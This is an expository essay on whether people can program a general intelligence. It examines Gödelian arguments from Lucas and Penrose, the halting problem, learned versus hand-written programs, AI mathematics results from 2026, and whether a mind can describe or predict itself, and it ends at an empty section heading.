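# Can people program a general intelligence? The arguments that they cannot, and what those arguments prove

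## What "programmed by humans" means, and four different doubts

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine able to do the range of intellectual tasks that people can do, including tasks nobody prepared it for. Since the early days of electronic computing, some mathematicians, philosophers and computer scientists have argued that people cannot program such a machine. Some appeal to theorems of mathematical logic, others to the complexity of the brain, the limits of human understanding or the difficulty of learning intelligence from examples. A more moderate group accepts that people might manage it and argues only that evolution, learning or self-improvement would be a better route. All of them might say "humans cannot program a general intelligence", but their claims would differ greatly in strength, partly because "general", "program" and "cannot" each have more than one meaning.

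### What counts as general

Researchers have not agreed on a definition of general intelligence. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of attempts to forecast AGI, lists several, including a machine that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) scores AI systems against a well-educated adult. It divides intelligence into ten equally weighted abilities, such as reasoning, memory and speed, and measures them with tests adapted from those psychologists use on people. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored 57 per cent overall and zero for storing new long-term memories.

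*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no exact meaning, because people differ from one another and there is no agreed list of tasks on which to compare them with a machine. This is fair, but it is as much a problem for sceptics as for enthusiasts. As *Pathways to AGI* (2026) points out, anyone who rules AGI out must have some definition of it in mind. A rough definition is enough to claim that machines must fall far short of people, but a claim about exactly where they stop needs a more precise one.

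The AI researcher Pei Wang (2007) distinguishes four meanings of "general" in *Artificial General Intelligence*, an online introduction that he still updates. A general system might solve all problems, solve all problems that people can solve, solve all problems that any computer can solve, or at least try any problem it can represent. Critics have attacked the field for promising a machine that solves everything, and Wang replies that no AGI researcher has proposed one. Mathematicians have proved that no program can solve every problem. That rules out the machine the critics describe, but a machine might still do what people do, since nobody has shown that people can solve every problem either.

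### Rules that people write and rules that a program learns

A program is a list of instructions that a computer follows step by step. In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950), the British mathematician Alan Turing described the obvious way to write a program for a task, which is to ask a person who does the task how he does it and then translate the answer into a table of instructions.

A programmer can build a spam filter by thinking about what spam looks like and writing rules. One rule might send a message to the spam folder if it contains the word "winner" and comes from an unknown address, and another might let through any message from a colleague. Such a filter is a hand-written program because somebody thought of every rule in it.

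The other way starts from mail that users have already sorted, say 1,000 spam messages and 1,000 wanted ones. The programmer writes a short program that calculates a weight for each word, but she writes no rule about any word herself. The program counts the spam messages and the wanted messages that contain the word, divides the first count by the second, and takes the natural logarithm of the ratio as the word's weight. If "winner" occurs in 40 spam messages and 2 wanted ones, its ratio is 20 and its weight is 3.0. If "meeting" occurs in 5 spam messages and 50 wanted ones, its ratio is 0.1 and its weight is −2.3. To judge a new message, the filter adds up the weights of its words and treats any total above zero as spam. A message that contains both words, and otherwise only words of weight zero, scores 0.7 and goes into the spam folder.

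The counting program is a learning program. The table of weights, with the instruction to add them up, is a trained model. The programmer wrote the counting program, but nobody wrote the 3.0 next to "winner". If the users had sorted different mail, the same counting program would have produced a different filter. Turing noticed that some readers would find this paradoxical, because a machine's rules are supposed to determine everything it will ever do. He answered that the rules for learning stay fixed, and that learning changes only lesser rules, which hold only temporarily. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States.

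"Programmed by humans" can therefore mean at least three things:

- People write the knowledge. Each rule or fact in the finished program is there because a person put it there.
- People write the learner. They write the learning program, and data or feedback settles what the trained model contains.
- People understand the result. They can explain what every part of it does and justify its being there.

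These are separate even in the toy filter. Nobody wrote its knowledge, but anyone can open the table, look up "winner" and trace its weight to forty-two old messages.

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, is also a trained model, but it has billions of adjustable numbers instead of the filter's table of words. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes the division of labour: "We design the rules of training, but not the specific behaviors that emerge". So people write the learner, or most of it, but they do not write the knowledge. Programs can help to write programs, as Turing expected, and the training text also shapes the model. Most of the people who wrote that text were not trying to instruct a machine.

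They also understand only fragments of the result. Nobody gave Claude a method for adding numbers. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that one version of Claude works out 36 + 59 along two paths at once, one for a rough total and one for the exact last digit. When someone asks Claude how it got 95, it describes carrying the one, the method taught in school. The researchers needed a few hours to understand what their technique revealed about a prompt of a few dozen words, and the technique captured only a fraction of the computation.

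OpenAI's researchers tried to make neural networks easier to understand by training small models in which most of the connections are zero. In one model, they isolated the few connections that close a quotation in computer code with the same mark that opened it. Those connections still did the task when the rest of the network was removed, and the model failed without them. The researchers fully understood this mechanism, but it was one small behavior in a small model. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) acknowledges that "we still understand very little" about how neural networks operate, and the researchers had trouble keeping their models intelligible beyond tens of millions of nonzero connections. Better methods may make larger models intelligible, but the knowledge in them would still not have been written by anyone.

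Turing wanted his question about thinking machines to cover a machine whose builders could not satisfactorily describe how it worked. He also expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant" of what went on inside it. Someone who says that a trained AGI would not count as programmed by people is using "programmed" in a stricter sense than Turing's.

### Four doubts

The broadest doubt is that no program can be an AGI, whatever its origin. People who hold this view reject mechanism, the thesis that whatever a human mind can do, some computer program can do. One working AGI on an ordinary computer would prove them wrong, whether people had written the program, trained it or bred it by artificial evolution. A demonstration that a program can reproduce what the brain does as accurately as thinking requires would also prove them wrong, even if no one had built such a machine.

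Someone with a doubt about designers accepts that some program would be a general intelligence but denies that people can produce it by design. The evidence needed to refute this depends on what they mean by programming. If people must write the knowledge themselves, only a hand-written AGI would refute the doubt. If writing the learner is enough, a trained AGI would refute it. If people must also understand the result, a trained AGI would refute it only once somebody had explained how it works. *Pathways to AGI* mentions speculation, including from Anthropic's president Daniela Amodei, that some current models have already reached a kind of AGI. If that were right, it would refute the doubt about computers, but someone who thinks that people could never write down the knowledge by hand would have no reason to change their mind.

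Others doubt only that anyone could supply enough labour, data or computing time. Turing reckoned that he produced about a thousand digits of program a day, so sixty people working steadily for fifty years might finish a machine that could converse competently, if none of their work was discarded. (That comes to about 1.1 billion digits, close to the storage he thought the task would need.) He concluded that "Some more expeditious method seems desirable", and proposed writing a program that simulates a child's mind and then educating it. Building a general intelligence with an acceptable amount of resources would answer this doubt, as would a sound estimate that the task needs fewer resources than the doubters suppose. The doubters also need to say what date they have in mind, because resources that were out of reach in 1950 may be routine now.

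The weakest doubt is that writing a general intelligence by hand, though possible, is less promising than another method. In their *Introduction* to a volume on the theory of AGI, Wang and Goertzel describe Kris Thórisson's "constructivist" approach, in which the designer supplies a small seed and the system grows its own code and architecture from it. Wang lists one system of this type, AERA, along with its opposite, Cyc, whose team expected to encode at least a million facts of everyday knowledge. A researcher may prefer AERA to Cyc without thinking Cyc's goal impossible. The only way to test that preference is to compare what each approach achieves for the same effort, and it would prove mistaken if the hand-written system reached general intelligence first or with less effort. Both camps would still be programming in the looser sense, since a person writes the seed.

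People often use an argument for one of these doubts to support another. Turing discussed an example. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every situation. A driver who knows what to do at a red light and at a green one may, for instance, meet a traffic light that shows both. Some people concluded from this that human beings are not machines, but that does not follow. A person's behaviour may obey laws of nature that a program could copy, even if nobody can state them as rules of conduct. They mistook a limit on what people can write down for a limit on what computers can do. People make the same mistake when they treat Ada Lovelace's 1843 remark about Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer, that it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform", as a limit on every machine, including machines that learn.

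The stronger claims do support some of the weaker ones. If no computer can be an AGI, then no programmer can design one, however much effort they put in. But the doubt about computers doesn't support the view that evolution or training is more promising than design, because programs that evolve or learn also run on computers.

### Turing machines, formal systems and the halting problem

To prove anything about all computers, mathematicians need a definition of a computer, and the standard one is the Turing machine. It has a tape, as long as the work requires, divided into cells that each hold one symbol. A head reads one cell at a time. For each symbol and each internal state of the machine, a finite table of rules specifies what to write in the cell, whether to move left or right, and which state to enter next, or whether to stop. Given enough time and tape, a Turing machine can carry out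 any computation that an ordinary computer can. One Turing machine can also imitate any other if it has the other's table on its tape, so computers differ in speed and storage but can all compute the same things in principle. This is true whether a person wrote the instructions or a learning program produced them.

A formal system is a set of axioms and rules of inference explicit enough that a program could apply them and check the results. It is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial, and sound if it proves only truths. A sound system must be consistent, because a statement and its denial cannot both be true, but a consistent system can be unsound. For example, a system whose only axiom is "7 is even" may never contradict itself, but its axiom is false. The most famous argument against thinking machines starts from Gödel's theorems, which concern what consistent formal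 systems cannot prove.

The halting problem is the task of deciding, for every program, whether it will ever stop. No program can do this. The computer scientist Christopher Strachey (1965) published a short proof in a letter to *The Computer Journal*; Turing had given him one in 1953, but he had forgotten the details. Suppose a program T could examine any program and correctly output "stops" or "never stops". Now write a program P that runs T on P itself and does the opposite of what T outputs. If T outputs "stops", P loops for ever, and if T outputs "never stops", P stops. T is wrong either way, so no such T exists.

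The theorem rules out a single program that can correctly tell, for every program, whether it stops. It does not rule out one that is right about most programs and gives no answer on the rest, and programmers prove every day that particular programs stop. The theorem does show that people who write every line of a program may still not know what it will do, which is one more reason to treat writing the knowledge and understanding the result as separate problems.

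### What "cannot" means

A program that solves the halting problem is logically impossible, because its description contains a contradiction. A device that completed infinitely many steps in a minute would involve no contradiction, and it could determine whether an ordinary program stops by running it through all those steps. But known physics offers no way to build such a device, so as far as anyone can tell, it is physically impossible.

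Infeasibility is a different doubt, that logic and physics permit a task but it would take more time or resources than anyone has. Turing's sixty programmers are a mild case. A more extreme case is the halting problem on a real computer, which has a fixed amount of memory and so a finite number of possible states. A checker could monitor a program that takes no outside input until the program either stopped or returned to an earlier state, after which it would repeat itself forever. The halting problem for a real machine is therefore solvable in principle. But Turing put the number of states of the computer at Manchester in 1950 at about 10<sup>50,000</sup>, and at that size the difference between infeasible and physically impossible hardly matters. Computer scientists call a problem intractable when it can be solved in principle but the time or memory needed grows too fast with the size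 of the problem.

The doubt about computers is correct only if general intelligence on a computer is logically or physically impossible. The doubt about designers could be correct for a logical reason, if a mind could not know its own program, or because the task is infeasible, if the brain were too complicated for people to work out. The doubt about cost is also a claim of infeasibility, while the doubt about method could be correct even if nothing were impossible. Decades of slow progress would therefore be evidence about cost and method, but very weak evidence that no computer could ever do the job.

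## The argument that minds can prove what no program can

The most famous argument against thinking machines rests on theorems that the logician Kurt Gödel published in 1931. They imply that for every consistent program that does arithmetic, there is a true sentence that the program can never prove. According to the argument, a person can see that the sentence is true, so no program can do everything that a mind can do. Logicians accept the theorems but disagree about whether a person can see that the sentence is true.

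### Gödel's two theorems

The theorems apply to formal systems that can do a modest amount of arithmetic. A common benchmark is Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about adding and multiplying whole numbers. Feferman (1995), in *Penrose's Gödelian Argument*, states both theorems for any system F that includes Peano arithmetic and whose axioms and rules a program could check:

- The first incompleteness theorem: if F is consistent, F does not prove its Gödel sentence, G(F).
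- The second incompleteness theorem: Peano arithmetic proves "if F is consistent, then G(F)". It follows that if F is consistent, F does not prove that F is consistent.

Under a condition somewhat stronger than consistency, F does not disprove G(F) either.

To prove this, Gödel first turned statements into numbers. Each symbol of F gets a number, say 1 for "0" and 2 for "=". The formula "0=0" then becomes 1, 2, 1, and using these as powers of successive primes gives 2<sup>1</sup> × 3<sup>2</sup> × 5<sup>1</sup> = 90. Factorising 90 recovers the formula. A proof is a list of formulas, so it has a number too, and whether one number encodes a proof of the formula encoded by another is a question of arithmetic, like whether one number divides another. F can therefore express "the formula with number x has no proof in F".

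Next he needed a sentence about its own number. McCullough (1995), in *Can Humans Escape Gödel?*, builds one as follows. Let sub(x, y) be the number of the formula you get by putting y in place of the variable in formula number x. The formula "the formula with number sub(x, x) has no proof in F" has a number of its own, n. Putting n in place of x gives the sentence G, "the formula with number sub(n, n) has no proof in F". By definition, sub(n, n) is the number of the formula you get by putting n in place of the variable in formula number n, and that formula is G. So G is true exactly when F does not prove G.

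Suppose F proves G. F can verify any particular calculation, so it can check that proof and prove "G has a proof". This is the denial of G, so F would prove both G and its denial. A consistent F therefore does not prove G. G means exactly that, so G is true.

The second theorem follows because the argument in the last paragraph can be written in elementary arithmetic, using numbers to stand for statements. F can therefore prove "if F is consistent, then G". If F could also prove "F is consistent", it could prove G, which no consistent F can do.

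G(F) is connected to the halting problem. It is equivalent to the statement that F is consistent, and F is consistent exactly when a program that lists its theorems and halts if it reaches "0=1" runs forever.

### The argument against mechanism

Lucas (1961), in *Minds, Machines and Goedel*, used the first theorem to argue that mechanism is false. In steps, the Oxford philosopher's argument is:

1. A machine running a program has a finite number of kinds of operation and starting assumptions. The statements it can produce as true are therefore the theorems of some formal system.
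2. A machine that models the mind must be able to do arithmetic, because people can.
3. If the machine is consistent, it therefore has a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true.
4. A person can see that this sentence is true.
5. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the mind.
6. The same goes for any other machine, so mechanism is false.

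Lucas compares the dispute to a game. The mechanist names a machine, and Lucas finds its Gödel sentence. The mechanist may add that sentence to the machine as an axiom, but the improved machine has a new Gödel sentence, and so does a machine with a built-in routine for adding Gödel sentences without end. Turing had objected that nobody triumphs over all machines at once, since another machine can always prove the sentence that the first one cannot. Lucas answers that he only needs to beat each candidate as it comes, because mechanism requires one particular machine that matches the mind.

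Lucas's claim that machines are formal systems has survived criticism fairly well. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that adopts unproved statements, such as Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replies that a machine that picks such statements at random might adopt the denial of its own Gödel sentence, which would leave it consistent but wrong. A machine that picks them by rule, he says, is a formal system again. This second point is a little too quick, because a machine may follow rules even though no program could print the list of statements it never withdraws. Gödel's original theorem does not cover such a list, but McCullough proves a more general version that does. It shows that any sound body of statements leaves out some truth if its own language can define which statements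 belong to it. This version helps Lucas less than it seems to, because it may also apply to minds.

### Whether a person can see that the sentence is true

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam objected in 1960 that Gödel's reasoning only lets a person prove "if the machine is consistent, its Gödel sentence is true". The machine can prove that too. *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* (Chalmers, 1995) includes this conditional among the things we should expect to be able to prove if our own reasoning were a formal system. To prove the Gödel sentence itself, the person also has to know that the machine is consistent.

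A mathematician may well know that a small system is consistent. Hardly anyone doubts the axioms of Peano arithmetic, so mathematicians accept its Gödel sentence, which Peano arithmetic cannot prove. But a program with the extra axiom "Peano arithmetic is consistent" proves the same sentence, so this does not separate people from machines. The argument has to work for a program that matches all of a person's mathematical ability. Chalmers points out that such a program might be as complicated as the brain, and there is no reason to think that anyone could examine it and determine that it was consistent.

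Lucas saw the difficulty and answers that the second theorem forbids only a formal proof of consistency inside the system, while a mind can go outside the system and argue informally. He adds that we have to assume our own consistency if thought is to be possible, but concedes that the most we can say is that the machine is consistent provided we are. This suggests a way to argue that the machine is consistent without inspecting it. If the machine matches my mind, as the mechanist claims, and my mind is consistent, then the machine is consistent and its Gödel sentence is true. But Gödel's theorem doesn't show that I know I am consistent or that I should accept the mechanist's claim that the machine is my equal, and the argument now depends on both.

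It is also unclear whether the mind "always has the last word", as Lucas put it. McCullough imagines a mathematician who starts with Peano arithmetic, adds its Gödel sentence, then adds the Gödel sentence of the larger system, and so on. She notices that a program could do all this, so she collects the infinite series into one system and starts again from there. Each time, she formalises more of her own reasoning and then concludes that what she has formalised is consistent. If she ever formalised all of it, including that last step, the resulting system would prove its own consistency and would therefore be inconsistent. If she always stops before that point, everything she can prove still fits into some formal system.

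Feferman quotes the logician George Boolos on a gap in the argument. Showing that no machine of a certain kind can print a certain sentence does not show that, if the mind is a machine, some truths lie beyond any proof a human mind can conceive. Gödel himself concluded only that either the mind surpasses every machine or there are problems the mind can never solve.

### Errors and contradictions

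Putnam also suggested to Lucas, in conversation, that people might be inconsistent machines. The ordinary rules of logic let you derive any statement from a contradiction, so an inconsistent formal system proves everything, including its Gödel sentence. If a person were such a system, there would be no statement that she could prove and the machine could not.

Lucas replies that people contradict themselves by mistake, not as a policy. They withdraw one of the statements when someone points out the clash, whereas an inconsistent system would go on to prove any statement. He also considers a machine that hides its contradictions by a rule, such as rejecting the longer of two conflicting proofs, and calls it arbitrary and irrational. When people discover that an axiom leads to a contradiction, he says, they give it up altogether and look for a better one.

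That is a fair description of people, but a program can also give up an axiom and look for a better one. Lucas insists that a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's results. He is right if its corrections eventually leave it with a consistent set of statements, but nobody can know in advance that they will. Naive set theory seemed like common sense until it turned out to be inconsistent, and Lucas admits that the same could conceivably happen to arithmetic.

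The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose, who took up Lucas's argument, has a different answer. Penrose (1996) agrees that mathematicians make mistakes, but he is interested in what they can perceive in principle. Their errors can be corrected against an impersonal standard of proof, and he believes this ideal is beyond computation. He grants that it may seem reasonable to suppose that actual mathematicians are computational even if the ideal is not, but he asks how they would then manage to strive for it.

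One answer is that programs already approximate things that no program can fully compute. Programmers can keep improving a program that settles many cases of the halting problem, though it will never settle them all. An AGI would need to match actual people, who make mistakes. Whether it could also match an idealised mathematician who never errs is a separate question, since no actual mathematician can.

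### Penrose's versions

Penrose made his case in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and at much greater length in *Shadows of the Mind* (1994). He says a simple version of the argument was always enough for him. On this version, mathematicians understand why a proof works, as they think they do, and do not blindly follow rules they cannot fathom. They should therefore be able to know their own methods and recognise them as sound. But if they could do this for a formal system that contained all their methods, they would also recognise that its Gödel sentence was true, which the system itself cannot prove.

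Penrose concluded in 1994 that mathematicians do not discover mathematical truths using an algorithm they could know to be sound. Chalmers thinks this is correct but does not rule out AI, because our reasoning could still be a sound program whose soundness we cannot establish.

Penrose thinks this is far-fetched for several reasons. He argues that if F captured our reasoning, we could look at its axioms one by one and see that they were true, and we could see that its rules were valid. Chalmers objects that this assumes the wrong kind of program. A simulation of a brain, or a neural network, takes in a statement and eventually outputs yes or no, without dividing into axioms and rules that anyone would recognise. A logician could construct an equivalent set of axioms and rules, but a single "rule" in it might be as complicated as the original network.

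Penrose also doubts that evolution could have produced such a program. It would have to deal with questions beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and these made no difference to the survival of our remote ancestors. He thinks natural selection favoured a general quality of understanding, which later proved useful in mathematics. This explanation is plausible, but it works equally well if a program could reproduce that understanding. A capacity to learn and reason that evolved for other purposes could be used in set theory either way.

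He grants that a trained robot's finished program may be unimaginably complicated, but argues that people would know the procedures that produced it, since AI researchers would have devised them. From those procedures, he argues, one could construct a formal system for everything such robots would ever firmly assert. Perhaps so, but people could construct that system without knowing whether it is sound. Similarly, the programmer of a spam filter knows exactly how the filter learned its weights but still has to test whether it sorts mail correctly.

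The logician Solomon Feferman found technical mistakes in Penrose's 1994 book. The most important concerned ω-consistency. A system is ω-consistent if it never proves that some number has a property while also proving, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that the number lacks that property. Penrose had wrongly treated the statement that F is ω-consistent as equivalent to a statement that some program never stops. He accepted the correction, used the simpler statement that F is consistent instead, and said that this improved his argument. Feferman agreed that the mistakes did not by themselves undermine Penrose's conclusions. His larger complaint was that the argument persuades nobody. He himself considered a computational model of the mind extremely implausible, and Penrose's reasoning had not strengthened that opinion.

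### "I am F"

*Shadows of the Mind* contains another argument, which Penrose regards as its central new one and which, he complains, almost all his critics overlooked. It does not require anyone to inspect F:

1. Suppose that F contains every method of mathematical proof open to me. For short, suppose that "I am F".
2. My methods are sound, so F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". On our supposition this axiom is true, so F′ is sound as well.
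4. The Gödel sentence of F′ is therefore true, and F′ does not prove it.
5. But I have just worked out that it is true, using only my own methods and the supposition that I am F. F′ has exactly these resources, so F′ does prove it.
6. This is a contradiction, so I am not F, whichever formal system F is.

Chalmers found this much more challenging than Lucas's argument and could not see an obvious flaw. On reflection, he and McCullough decided that the flaw was the assumption that I know my methods are sound. They argued that this assumption leads to a contradiction by itself, whether or not I am a formal system.

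Under a few assumptions, any reasoner who is certain she is consistent will contradict herself, whether or not she is a program. Her beliefs here are only what she would assert as beyond doubt. The assumptions are that whenever she believes something she also believes that she believes it, that she accepts the logical consequences of her beliefs, and that she knows both of these facts about herself. Gödel's method gives a sentence G equivalent to "she does not believe G". If she believed G, she would believe that she believes it and, because she knows what G means, also that she does not. She can work this out, so she concludes that, being consistent, she does not believe G, and that G is therefore true. But now she believes G, and so believes that she believes it, which contradicts her conclusion that she does not.

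McCullough makes the same point with a thought experiment. A scientist connects probes to a woman's brain so that a light marked "yes" flashes if she believes the answer to a question is yes, and a light marked "no" flashes if she believes it is no. He asks her whether the "no" light will flash. Either belief would be wrong, because the light flashes exactly when she believes it won't. Someone who never makes mistakes would therefore form no belief either way, and the correct answer would be no. But if she is certain that she never makes mistakes, this reasoning will lead her to believe that the answer is no, which makes the light flash and her belief false. Neither thinking harder nor having a mind that no computer can simulate would help her. McCullough concludes that if Penrose's argument excluded a computational theory of the mind, it would exclude every other mathematical theory of the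 mind too. *On the Anti-Mechanist Arguments* (2020) likewise accepts that it follows from Gödel's theorems that we cannot prove that we are consistent.

Penrose replies that the contradiction arises only if the reasoner is allowed to have beliefs about anything. His argument needs only statements of the form "this program never stops". A being that correctly announced whether each program stops, and announced nothing else, could privately believe that all its announcements were true without contradiction, because the sentence G is not the kind of statement it announces. He also points out that he supposes only "I am F", whereas Chalmers's version supposes "I know that I am F".

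The reply shows that trust in one's own soundness, if restricted in this way, need not be contradictory, but it doesn't show that people are entitled to such trust. The being in the example has the answer to every halting question, which no mathematician claims to have. So the argument establishes at most that mathematicians cannot both be certain of their own soundness about such statements and have methods that a formal system captures. Penrose rejects the formal system, but a mechanist can reject the certainty instead. Penrose warns that all of science would collapse if our mathematical reasoning were fundamentally unsound. But our reasoning can be sound even if we cannot be certain that it is, and people have so far done science without that certainty.

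### Accuracy, trust and human-level reasoning

A recent theorem looks at first like a rigorous version of Lucas's argument. Panigrahy and Sharan (2025), in *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, originally titled "Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence", consider AI systems that may either answer a question or abstain. They define three properties:

- A system is accurate if it never gives a false answer.
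- A group of people trust a system if they assume that it is accurate.
- A system has human-level reasoning if, whenever a human has a provably correct solution to a problem, the system has some chance of solving it too.

They prove that no system that is accurate and trusted can also have human-level reasoning. The simplest version of the proof is close to Strachey's proof about the halting problem, except that the system can decline to answer. Suppose A is a system that always responds when asked about a program, and Q is a program that asks A whether Q stops. If A answers "stops", Q loops forever, and if A gives any other response, Q stops. An accurate A can never answer "stops", because that answer would be false. So Q stops. People who trust A to be accurate can follow this short proof and conclude that Q stops, but A cannot give that answer.

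Panigrahy and Sharan prove similar results for planning and for finding a path through a network. One of their results applies even to questions with a time limit. For any number of steps T, there is a program that a short proof shows does not stop within T steps, but an accurate system must abstain on that program unless the system itself runs for almost T steps.

The human solver assumes that A is accurate, and A does not. Without that assumption, the human can conclude only that Q stops if A is accurate, and a machine can prove that too. This is Putnam's objection again. The assumption may also be wrong, since the definition of trust allows it to rest on tests or on a mistaken theory. If A is inaccurate and answers "stops", everyone who trusts A will "prove" that Q stops while Q loops for ever. Another computer program that trusted A could give the same proof. The theorem is about the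 difference between reasoning about a system from outside and being that system, and people are in A's position when the question is about them, as the woman with the probes discovered.

Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every AI system, or to show that it is superior. Their main theorem covers only systems that never give a false answer. They also prove a similar theorem about programs that may make random choices, for systems that may sometimes be wrong about whether such a program stops. The system must always finish, and the probability that it gives an answer must be within 0.25 of the probability that the answer is right. For every such system, there is a program that provably stops with a probability of at least 0.99, but on which the system always abstains. Neither theorem applies to a system that is sometimes confidently wrong about such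 questions.

### What AI systems did in mathematics in 2026

Many people who find Lucas's argument attractive also believe that mathematics takes insight and that machines have none. Feferman thought it ridiculous to suppose that mathematicians find proofs by generating them mechanically until one ends with the right theorem. They use rules of thumb, experience and inspiration, and he thought machines cannot share the understanding this requires. Penrose expected that sensitive questioning would usually, in the end, expose a computer that had no real understanding.

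Recent results count against these claims about what machines can do. The research organisation Epoch AI tests AI systems on FrontierMath, a collection of difficult mathematics problems. When Epoch introduced the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best system solved about 5 per cent of its 50 problems. Epoch later corrected errors in 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and released a revised Tier 4 of 43 problems in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6 per cent on the revised set and then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026). The two sets of problems differ, but the corrections are unlikely to explain most of the rise.

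On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an unreleased model (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The rest do not, and The Next Web reports OpenAI's warning that they could contain errors (*OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, October 2026). Until mathematicians have checked them, we won't know how many of the 722 manuscripts contain correct proofs.

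Gödel's theorem holds however many of these results turn out to be correct. If everything a model would ever output as proved forms a consistent formal system, that system has a Gödel sentence that the model will never output as proved. Lucas said from the start that a machine might outdo people in nearly every respect and still have this one weakness. The results therefore don't refute him directly, but they make it harder to believe that the weakness has much to do with mathematical insight. A model isn't limited to the theorems of Peano arithmetic, and can reach the conclusion that arithmetic is consistent by the same informal reasoning people use. The only sentence Lucas could use against it would encode the entire model, with its billions of numbers. Nobody could see that such a sentence was true, especially since current models sometimes contradict themselves.

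### Which machines the argument would exclude

None of the six steps in Lucas's argument involves a programmer, so the argument applies to evolved and trained programs as much as to hand-written ones. Lucas wrote that the dispute is about how minds operate, not how they come into being. Penrose directed his argument at neural networks, genetic algorithms and even robots that had undergone natural selection. An appeal to Gödel therefore cannot support the view that people cannot write a general intelligence but that evolution or training on a computer could produce one.

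Both men left room for artificial minds of another sort. Lucas allowed that a sufficiently complicated assembly of valves and relays might one day acquire a mind of its own, but he would then no longer call it a machine. But any number of relays following fixed rules amounts to a Turing machine, so by his own argument such an assembly would have to do something that the rules for its parts did not determine. Penrose hoped to find what computers lack in an undiscovered theory of physics whose laws no computer could fully simulate. If he were right, engineers might one day build a thinking device that used those laws, but it would not be a computer running a program.

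## Whether a mind can know its own program

Someone who accepts that a program could be a general intelligence may still doubt that people could design one. According to a popular saying, a brain that was simple enough to understand would be too simple to do the understanding. The argument behind the saying has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To build a machine as intelligent as itself, a mind must fully understand itself.
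2. No system can fully understand itself.
3. So no mind can build its equal.

The saying is partly about how complicated the brain is, but these premises apply to minds of any size. If they were true, an AGI could not build its equal either. Whether they are true depends on what "understand" means. Understanding a system could mean having a complete description of it, predicting everything it will do, or proving that its reasoning is sound. A system can have a complete description of itself. It cannot always predict what it will do, and there are limits to what it can prove about itself, but a builder does not need to predict everything a system will do or prove that its reasoning is sound.

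### Having a complete description

A system that contained a complete description of itself would seem to need endless room. The description would be part of the system, so it would have to include a description of itself, which would have to include another, and so on. Programmers have a way round this. Here is a complete program in the language Python:

```
a = 'print("a =", repr(a)); print(a)'
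print("a =", repr(a)); print(a)
```

The first line stores a piece of text under the name a. The second line contains two instructions. The first prints "a =" followed by repr(a), which in Python is the stored text in quotation marks, and this reproduces the program's first line. The second prints the stored text without quotation marks. That text is identical to the program's second line, so the output is the whole program.

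The stored text describes only the second line, so there is no endless series of descriptions. The program produces the first line by putting quotation marks around the stored text. In the late 1940s, the mathematician John von Neumann designed a self-copying machine on the same principle. The machine follows its stored instructions to build a new machine and then copies the instructions into it. Living cells use their DNA in much the same way.

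A program can do more with its own text than print it. The American logician Stephen Kleene proved the recursion theorem in 1938. Let f be any procedure that turns the text of one program into the text of another and always finishes. Then some program e does exactly what the program f(e) does. Suppose you want a program that counts the letters in its own text. Let f turn any text p into the program "print the number of letters in p". By the theorem, some program e does what f(e) does, so e prints the number of letters in its own text.

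To prove this, for any program x, let d(x) be the program "run x on its own text, and if the output is a program, run that program". Let v be a program that takes x and outputs f(d(x)), and let e be d(v). Running e runs v on its own text, which outputs f(d(v)), and then runs that output. Since d(v) is e, running e does the same thing as running f(e).

A program can therefore contain a complete and correct description of itself, and can calculate from it anything that a program could calculate from another program's description. Printing its own text is not the same as understanding it, but if people can't understand themselves, the reason can't be that nothing can contain a complete description of itself. A person also wouldn't need to hold the description in her head, since she could consult it on a computer.

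A description of the rules a person's brain follows would still be correct after she had read it. Reading it would change her memory, but a program's rules can stay the same while its memory changes, as in Turing's comparison of a learning machine to a country with a constitution. A description that also listed everything in her memory would be out of date once she had read it.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

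Suppose a robot comes to a fork in the road. Its control program includes a routine that takes the text of any control program and forecasts whether a robot running it will go left or right. By the recursion theorem, there is a control program that applies the routine to its own text and then does the opposite of what the routine forecasts, so the forecast is wrong.

A more sophisticated routine would not solve the problem. If the routine simulates the robot step by step, the simulated robot will run its own forecasting routine, which will simulate another robot, and so on without ever producing a forecast. The proof about the halting problem has the same form, but it concerns whether a program will ever stop, whereas the robot has only two options and can take either in a second.

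The limit comes from the forecaster's position, as it did for the woman with the probes in the last section. A second computer with a copy of the robot's program could forecast the robot's choice correctly, provided the robot did not receive the forecast. The limit also does not apply to everything a system does. A robot that always turns left, whatever its routine forecasts, can correctly forecast that it will turn left.

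People can build a program without being able to predict everything it will do. A programmer who could predict every answer an AGI would give would have little need for it. Programmers who write a chess program stronger than themselves cannot predict its moves, because if they could, they would play as well as it does. But they know how it chooses a move and have good reason to expect it to win.

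Some people misapply the halting problem to argue that nobody can program an AGI. They observe that an intelligent being can keep asking "Why?" about any answer for as long as it likes. A programmer, they argue, would therefore have to specify when the machine should accept an answer and when it should ask again. They claim that no rule could do this for every input, because such a rule would have to solve the halting problem.

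A machine can decide when to stop asking questions in a conversation without solving the halting problem. If its rule is to stop after five questions, it will always stop. A better rule might compare the likely value of another answer with the time it would take to get it. The machine would sometimes stop too early or too late, as people do. The programmer also doesn't have to decide in advance how the machine will respond to each input, since she can let it learn from experience which answers are worth following up.

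### Proving that one's reasoning is sound

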